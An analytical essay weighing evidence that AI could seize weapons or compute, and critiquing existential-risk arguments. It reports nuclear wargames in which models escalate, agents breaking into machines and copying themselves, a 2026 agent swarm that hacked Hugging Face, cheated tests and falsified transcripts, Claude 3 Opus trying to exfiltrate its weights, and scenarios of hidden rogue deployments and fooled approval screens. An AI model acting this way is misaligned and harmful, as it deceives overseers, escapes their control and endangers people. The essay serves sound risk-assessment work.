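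Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* describes this as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". That is fair if the mission runs from the order to the explosion, but people supplied the vehicles, the explosive, the connection to the controls and the objective. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury also submits its plan for approval before carrying it out, so a person could have stopped the attack before it began. The public account comes largely from the company, which was advertising a product.

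Fury reads the documentation for each vehicle and writes commands in the format that the vehicle already accepts, without changes to the flight controller. After seizing a weapon, an AI would need to learn which commands it accepts, among other steps, and a model that can read a manual may find this fairly easy. General-purpose models are also improving at this kind of work. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* introduced Drone-Bench, which tests whether a model can make a flying drone locate something and follow it, as in aerial surveillance. Anthropic thinks models are on track to use off-the-shelf robots about as easily as coding agents use software tools.

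In the trial with the least human control, a Ukrainian drone maker sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The company confirmed that it did this about two years ago. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones killed two Russian soldiers, but it treats the story with caution and describes the mission as a one-off. If the account is right, software has already chosen human targets on a real battlefield, though the drones were still carrying out the mission their owners had given them.

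| Trial | Who gave the order | What the AI decided | What people could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022 to 2024 | The test team set up the fights | How to fly and manoeuvre | Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time |
| Scout AI, 2026 | A commander stated an objective | The plan, who did what, and apparently when to detonate | A person could reject the plan |
| YFQ-44A, 2026 | The Air Force ran the test | How to find and target a simulated threat | A human supervised the launch |
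| Bakhmut, about 2024 | People launched the drones with a general instruction to destroy | What to attack | No human was in the loop after launch |

In every row of the table, the owners wanted the AI to have the weapon. None of these trials included an owner who tried to take it back by changing the passwords or jamming the radio link.

### Deciding to use them

Other researchers leave out the hardware and study what models choose when a game gives them weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible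 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

| Level reached during the game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
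| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. The bottom row is easy to misread because the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, to imitate the confusion of war. That rule produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes still describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war, but the only deliberate case was Gemini's, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. Still, the accident rule only partly excuses GPT-5.2, because most people would consider an expanded nuclear campaign a nuclear war.

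Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

There are good reasons not to read these figures as forecasts. The games rewarded winning and always ended with a winner, so making concessions was poor play under the rules. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, including one who was "unpredictable" and tolerant of risk, which may explain some of the recklessness in that role. No people played, so the results don't show whether they would have been more restrained under the same rules, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts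 in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The results also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the sides it played in games without a deadline, and in all of the sides it played in games with one. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. But whether a tester described GPT-5.2 as restrained or dangerous would have depended on which of these games they ran.

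The results vary so much with the scenario that it is hard to give a single rate at which AI would use nuclear weapons. Nuclear decisions also arise outside crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of simulations, 14,400 in three stages, of autonomous agents in catastrophic scenarios. According to a survey, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), they found that models can engage in catastrophic behaviour and deception on their own, and that stronger reasoning often made this more likely. The number of runs makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make the scenarios more realistic.

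All these studies measure propensity rather than capability. They can't measure a model's ability to seize weapons, because the game gives the player an arsenal from the start. Choosing a nuclear strike from a list takes the same skill as choosing a retreat, so whether a model launches missiles in the game doesn't show whether it could hack, forge an order or fly a drone.

Payne's games also don't test whether a model would use a weapon against the wishes of the people in charge, because the model plays the head of state and any strike it orders is authorised. The July attack is better evidence on this question, since the agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits, though their target was a company's computers rather than a weapon.

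### Getting in without permission

There appears to be no published test in which an AI tries to take over a weapon system without authorization, though militaries may have run such tests in secret. The nearest public result is Claude Mythos Preview's occasional success in AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. This result has some bearing on weapons because warships, for example, can use industrial control systems to run their engines and put out fires, but a simulated plant is very different from a missile battery.

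A famous story about an AI drone attacking its own operator describes a thought experiment, though it can be mistaken for a real test. The story comes from a 2023 account of a military conference, which said that the drone attacked in a simulation because the operator had forbidden it to destroy its targets. Willison (2023) reproduces the account and its correction.

The best public evidence on how hard it is to break into weapon systems comes from tests by humans, and it is dated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed security tests that the Department of Defense ran between 2012 and 2017. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major weapon systems they tested during development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of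 it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

The testers mostly used simple methods. Several weapon systems ran commercial software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. Operators often didn't notice the intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. One system's alarm correctly indicated an intrusion but didn't help operators, because it always showed red. Repairs were also slow, and one programme had fixed only 1 of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

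In the examples GAO gives, testers watched operators' screens, manipulated systems, deleted data and displayed a message saying to insert two quarters to continue. GAO doesn't describe anyone firing a weapon, so "full control" may not have included that. The systems were also still in development, so engineers could still fix them before soldiers received them.

Weapons programme officials and testers disagreed about how realistic the tests were, much as AI researchers disagree about sandboxes. Some programme officials objected that testers had received more information and access than a real enemy would have. Officials from the test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real enemies can spend months or years on an attack, while one test team had only 41 hours with its system. Both points are sound, so the tests could have overstated or understated how vulnerable the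 weapons were. An AI would probably have plenty of time but no inside information, and GAO's report doesn't show which would matter more.

Later, less detailed audits suggest that the weaknesses persist. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, rates a system "survivable" if it can withstand both physical and electronic attack. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 6 of the 12 systems it could rate were survivable, 2 were partly so and 4 were not, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. The 50% share of survivable systems is higher than the 30% over the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to establish progress, since the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

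DOT&E also lists networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers, and notes that the Air Force had not yet run a cyber assessment of Block 20, new software for the centres where commanders plan and direct air operations. That gap could matter more than a flaw in one aircraft, because an intruder in such a centre might not need to break into any weapon if it could send orders that crews believed were genuine.

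The public may learn less about weapons testing in the future. In June 2026 GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of oversight by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Even less is public about nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's inspector general completed the *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) but published none of it. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reported that the agency that maintains US warheads was still trying to list which of its systems might have cyber weaknesses.

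### What an intruder would still lack

Given AISI's results, it now seems a modest assumption that an AI could match the hacking skill of GAO's testers. Such an AI would still have to overcome obstacles that the testers didn't.

Many weapons have no direct connection to the internet. Programme officials told GAO that this made those weapons safer than other systems, but GAO thought the officials were underestimating other ways in, including radio and radar receivers and links to less secure systems. Separation from the internet therefore doesn't rule out an attack, but an AI would have to find a path through a connected network or get control of a suitable transmitter in the right place.

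Some paths to controlling a weapon require someone to be physically present. GAO describes one system that kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but failed to stop insiders or people who were close enough to touch it. A human spy could exploit that weakness, but an AI would have to deceive, pay or threaten somebody into doing it, and each accomplice might report the attempt.

If a weapon needs a person's approval to fire, controlling its software may not be enough to fire it. This protection is weaker when the person relies on a screen, because an intruder might get a genuine approval by showing a false picture. GAO's testers could see and manipulate what operators were working with. Approving a plan in advance, as Fury's users do, helps only if the system then keeps to the plan. In Payne's games, Claude's mid-level actions went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Claude was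 misleading an opponent rather than its own commander, so this result is a reason to test whether AI systems depart from approved plans, not evidence that they do.

Finally, an AI that seized weapons would need to resupply them to keep using them. A hijacked server keeps working for as long as its owner pays the electricity bill, but a hijacked attack drone has one battery and usually one warhead, and people have to bring replacements. How much this limits an AI depends on its goal. A single strike would require only a few minutes of control, so the AI might never have to survive a determined attempt to remove it. Holding armed force over months would require fuel, ammunition, repairs and the people or machines that supply them. No trial has tested whether an AI could secure any of these over time against the owners' will.

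### How the evidence compares with that for compute

| | Compute | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in without permission | Agents have done it on real systems | No public test or confirmed case |
| Making it work | Agents have installed models on test machines they broke into | Agents have operated weapons that people gave them |
| Keeping it against the owner's efforts | No known success | No public test |
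| Acting without instructions | Seen on real systems | Studied mainly in simulations |
| Supplies needed afterwards | Electricity and a network connection | Fuel, ammunition, repairs and often human crews |

The evidence that AI could acquire compute is much further along than the evidence that it could control weapons. Researchers have combined break-in and installation in a single run, and they can check their results against at least one large real incident. No public demonstration has combined hacking with flying a drone. The same model may now be able to do both, but separate successes don't show that it could go from breaking into a corporate network to directing a drone.

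The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about weapons than about compute. AI companies and institutes publish many of their tests, and outsiders have found incidents that the companies missed. Militaries hide both their failures and their best results, as they did with the X-62A's record. If an AI had taken over a weapon in a classified exercise, the public might not hear of it for years.

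### When people hand over the missing steps

An AI doesn't have to overcome an obstacle that its owners remove. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let a be the chance that an AI gets access to a weapon's controls, u the chance that, once it has access, it tries to use the weapon against its owners' wishes, and e the chance that such an attempt works. The chance of an unauthorised attack is then

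a × u × e.

Suppose u is 1% and e is 90%. If the AI has to break in and has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, a is 0.001 and the chance of an attack is about one in 110,000. If the military has already connected the AI to the controls, a is 1 and the chance is about one in 110. Being given access makes the AI a thousand times more likely to attack, even though it is no more skilled or hostile.

The trials of operating skill matter most in that second case. They provide almost no evidence about a, but they help to estimate e, and they may lead armies to raise a by connecting more weapons. Scout AI's chief technology officer wants to go from tens of uncrewed systems to what he calls the world's largest autonomous defence fleet. If a force of that size stopped reviewing each plan because review was too slow, it would remove the authorisation step. Machines that refuelled and rearmed the drones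 would also remove much of the supply problem.

Militaries can hand over some of these steps to AI and keep others. The X-62A's pilots gave the AI the controls but kept a switch that it could not override. A ground crew that still loads every missile by hand limits the damage even if the software fails completely. An assessment of a military AI therefore needs to list what the system can already access and who can cut it off, alongside its scores, because a high score on Drone-Bench could belong to a harmless laboratory model or to one that controls an armed aircraft.

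## How existential-risk arguments use these results, and where they go too far

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. It would be far larger than an AI turning one armed aircraft on its owners, though that could kill many people. No test can measure existential risk directly. People who argue that AI poses it start from test results or theory, then add claims about what AI would try to do and whether anyone could stop it. Some of these arguments go beyond the evidence, as do some arguments that the danger is negligible.

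### Six claims between a test and a catastrophe

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| An AI passes tests of the separate steps | Component tests that cover every step it can't avoid |
| It completes the chain when people instruct and equip it | Complete laboratory runs, with a list of everything the researchers supplied |
| It can do so against real defenders | Runs on ordinary networks whose security staff look for intruders and remove them |
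| It would try without instructions | Records of what agents do in normal work, on a scale large enough to reveal rare behaviour |
| It could hold out against a coordinated response | Measurements of how fast companies and police remove copies and how fast the AI replaces them |
| It could thereby cause an irreversible disaster | A specific account of how control of computers or weapons leads to harm that people can't undo, with evidence for each part |

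Most of these claims include the ones above them, so claims further down the table need stronger evidence. The exception is the claim that an AI would try, because it concerns propensity rather than capability. An agent may try to copy itself long before it can succeed, or may never try even if it could.

Evidence about how likely AIs are to try to escape also transfers poorly from one setting to another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its own tests. Neither result shows how often AIs in general try to escape.

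### What some well-known arguments assume

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into premises about AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the chance that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
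| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

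Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Component tests bear mainly on the first premise. The July attack is some evidence for the fourth, since the agents took machines that nobody had offered them, but Carlsmith's premise concerns damage of more than a trillion dollars. No experiment so far provides much evidence about whether humanity would permanently lose power, so his 40% estimate for that is a judgement about systems that nobody has tested.

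Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely even less on tests. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They compare humanity to a person playing a strong chess program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Because their argument concerns far more capable systems, a laboratory test of an AI worm can neither confirm nor refute it. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI would start with whatever access people had given it, and the comparison doesn't show how it would get more.

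METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) tries to fill part of that gap. In its scenario, a model gets loose because somebody steals or publishes its weights, or because the model copies them out itself. The copies earn money, perhaps through email fraud, then buy computing power and spread it across sites that the authorities can't easily find. METR found no decisive barrier to the copies growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. This is an argument that such growth is possible, and nobody has demonstrated most of the stages. The self-funding agents that have since run out of money suggest that earning it is harder than it sounds, at least for agents that don't steal.

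The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, made a more limited claim. It concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The July agents lost their access within days, which is consistent with that conclusion. But the report came out in February, so its conclusion can't cover later models.

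### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade released a public simulator alongside its self-copying experiments. It combines the measured success rates and copying times, and assumes that the copies never run out of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reported that Opus produced 13,000 simulated copies in 12 hours under these conditions. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

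A short calculation reproduces it. Palisade measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and at 45 minutes each, 12 hours allow 16 rounds. If every agent makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of agents at the end is

(1 + p)¹⁶.

With Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, that is 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,000. The result is very sensitive to p because 1 + p is raised to the 16th power.

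| Assumption | Agents after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Every copy succeeds as often as Opus 4.6 (81%) | About 13,000 |
| Every copy succeeds as often as Qwen3.6-27B (33%) | About 96 |
| One Opus agent makes Qwen copies, which succeed 19% of the time | About 66 |
| Every copy is as good as Opus but finds a suitable target in only one round in ten | Between three and four |

The third row is closest to the experiment, in which Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because it had no access to its own weights. The headline figure therefore seems to require copies as capable as Opus, which Palisade's agents never made. Even the lower figures depend on nobody removing a copy.

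The simulator is useful for planning. If an AI could ever copy itself this reliably, defenders who took a day to respond would be too late, which is a good reason to count how many suitable servers are exposed now. But the simulator is not evidence that the copies would find those servers or keep control of them.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, went further. He told The Guardian, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. For that to be true, the AI would have to survive a coordinated response, and Palisade's experiment included no response. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less scary on a company network with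 even moderate monitoring. He is probably right about such networks, but an AI looking for computers could avoid them, and nobody has measured how many suitable machines it would find elsewhere.

### Amodei and the "entire internet"

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expressed a "worry" that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of" taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was imagining agents as misaligned as those in the July attack but more capable. People often cite the essay as a forecast that AI worms will appear within that time, which overstates his claim.

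The window runs from March to September 2027, so it hasn't opened yet. Even when it closes, the outcome may not show whether Amodei was right, because he wrote about what a swarm could do, and neither a year without an attack nor a single AI worm would settle that. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Dhamani considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies.

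The damage figure is easier to defend than the claim about control. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental kill switch. An AI attack several times as costly as those worst cases is therefore imaginable. But a worm can destroy data without keeping control of any machine, so persistent control is a much stronger claim. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android television boxes, but that is a tiny fraction of the billions of devices online.

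Security specialists also differ on what would limit a swarm. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and anyone using an open one has to pay for compute. Lee called this "a clear leash". Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti replied, in effect, that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption by making adequate decisions quickly. These views are compatible, because a swarm that would be hard to sustain could still do harm before it was stopped.

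A month later, Zhou and Freeman described how a swarm might escape that constraint by running on hijacked household devices, with the number of infected devices doubling over a period of days. Their experiments did not demonstrate this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that GLM-5.2, the model that spread, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server because the simulated devices couldn't hold it. The other open models couldn't complete the sequence on their own, and they made no effective use of the option to ask a larger model for help.

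Anthropic expects a future with agents on all types of hardware, some beyond human control, but called this "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still saw "vendor exaggeration", according to Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. The experiments best fit the view of Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who thought Anthropic's post made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction and said that the likelihood is unknown but "not zero".

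### Cotra's "more than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the July attack, wrote afterwards that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the typical cheating publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Some also falsified the record of what they were doing. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that at least 96 transcripts showed a command the agent clearly hadn't run.

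She thinks another jump of the same size in agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try very hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside their developer. She expected agents to be able to set one up within six months. In her scenario, they could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to catch them and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. By the time governments and armies depended on those models, the agents might be able to seize real power.

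Many readers took this to mean a takeover within six months. On August 30 Cotra expanded the passage to explain the route. The six months apply only to the hidden deployment, which puts her date for it at the end of February 2027.

This route avoids several obstacles that an escaped AI would face. The company would keep paying for the hardware, and nobody would organise a response to agents they didn't know about. An assessor who considers only escape onto the internet would miss this route.

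The percentage is hard to defend because nobody knows how long the full path is, and the remaining part may be much harder than the part already covered. Going from one cheating agent to 700 took a shared message board and a flawed test, but to gain lasting control of a company, the agents would have to spend months deceiving people who were watching for misbehavior. Some readers also asked how the agents would get weapons or other means of force. Cotra's answer depends on governments handing over control, which would take far longer than six months.

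Others questioned her reading of the agents' motives and suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks. The apparent self-sacrifice is weaker evidence than it seems. Many agents believed they were "poisoned", meaning that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they seemed to have little to lose by giving up their run. The agent that started one set of risky experiments refused when its own turn came. But an agent with a large remaining budget gave it up after others pressed it to, so the agents' own scores don't explain all of the cooperation.

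The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes him as writing that public evidence was "totally consistent" with agents having set up lasting deployments at OpenAI or stolen their own weights. That is true, but evidence can be consistent with something without making it likely, and the absence of any report of a theft counts slightly against one. Patel doubted that it had happened, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That reasoning is also weak, because agents following Cotra's scenario would avoid doing anything visible. Cotra's prediction about a hidden deployment is more useful than either remark because people can look for one.

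### Mistaking the lack of a case for a lack of ability

Sceptics can also go too far, by treating the absence of a known case as proof that AIs can't do something. In early July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew of hundreds of agents working together to attack anything, and a sceptic who concluded that they couldn't would have been proved wrong within days.

How much an absence proves depends on how likely the public would be to know of a case if AIs had the ability. Call that chance v. If someone's initial estimate that AIs have the ability is q, then after a period with no known case it should be

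q(1 − v) / (q(1 − v) + 1 − q).

Suppose q is 20%. If an able AI would very likely have tried and been noticed by now, so that v is 80%, the estimate falls to about 5%. If able models are only months old, seldom try and often go unnoticed, v might be 5%, and the estimate falls only to 19%. The second case seems closer to the truth for quietly holding a few stolen servers. Everyone would notice an AI seizing a large share of the internet, so v for that outcome depends almost entirely on whether an able AI would have tried.

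Company policy is also a poor guide. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold and moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Models became much better at autonomous replication over roughly the same period.

### Multiplying small chances

Another way to underestimate a risk is to list many stages that must all happen, give each a modest probability and multiply. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that such early estimates were educated guesses, not based on a statistical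 model.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they forget that each estimate should assume all the earlier stages succeeded, and should take into account what they would have learned from that success.

Multiplying the average chances of passing each stage can cause a large error. For example, the next AI might have a 10% chance of being strong, in which case it passes each of three stages 90% of the time, and a 90% chance of being weak, in which case it passes each only 10% of the time. Its average chance at any one stage is 18%, and multiplying three of those gives 0.6%. The correct chance of passing all three is 7.4%, because an AI that has passed two stages is very probably strong and so likely to pass the third.

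Critics of the "fallacy" label reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid method. If the estimates are sound, the small product is correct, and the label lets people dismiss any low number without saying which estimate is wrong. Long stories can also lead people to overestimate probabilities. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone. A vivid account of AI agents taking over a company, then a government, then an army could inflate estimates in the same way.

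A small product of probabilities isn't a mistake in itself. A reader should check whether each estimate assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and whether the list covers the main alternative routes. A list built around escape, for example, would leave out Cotra's route through the developer.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that writers on existential risk often reach alarming numbers through barely supported steps. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, he examines Carlsmith's argument among others. His main target is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad grants that some power helps with many goals, but he says the argument needs the much stronger claim that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

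Several mathematical results indicate that, in simplified settings, agents with a wide range of goals tend to keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argues that these results don't establish that real AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

The July attack fits his distinction well. Many of the agents sought logins and machines as a means to a better test score, which is evidence for the modest claim but very little evidence for the strong one. It does weaken any suggestion that power-seeking exists only in theorems. Palisade adds a reason to expect more power-seeking: developers now train agents on long tasks, and an agent does better on those if it keeps running and controls more resources.

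Thorstad's own estimate is harder to accept than his criticism. When Carlsmith asked reviewers for their estimates, Thorstad put the overall probability below 0.001% and Soares put it above 77%. Spread evenly over six premises, those answers correspond to about 15% and 96% per premise. Two thoughtful people can differ by that much on questions with so little data, and multiplying across the six premises makes their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than 77,000. An estimate as low as Thorstad's needs strong evidence against several premises at once, not just doubts about the arguments for them.

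### What justifies a precaution

A probability too low to justify believing a claim can still be high enough to justify acting on it. GovAI's figure for the loss from the worst worms is $100 billion. A 5% chance that a model could cause such a loss can justify spending billions to prevent it, even though the claim that the model can cause it is 95% likely to be false.

People on both sides make mistakes when they confuse whether AIs can already escape or take over with whether precaution is justified. Advocates of precaution may feel they have to claim that AIs already have these abilities, when a modest chance would support their case. Opponents may show that the claim is unproven and wrongly conclude that nobody needs to act.

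More burdensome precautions also need stronger evidence. Cutting test computers off from the internet is a small burden, and results on separate steps are enough to justify it. Amodei's first proposal was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same within hours. Giving this access is also a fairly small burden, and it would produce better evidence. Limiting the pace of AI development worldwide would delay medicines and other benefits that Amodei himself expects, so it needs a stronger case.

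Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss isn't enough to justify a precaution, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any precaution. The probability itself needs some support, and at present it has little. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Until the estimates are better supported, the easiest precautions to defend are those worth taking anyway, such as patching exposed servers, which also keeps out human criminals.

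Precautions make forecasts harder to judge afterwards. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed. If companies act on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been right or wrong, and a forecaster who always credits the precautions can never be shown wrong. Forecasters could avoid this by stating in advance what they expect with and without the new safeguards, and what result would change their minds.
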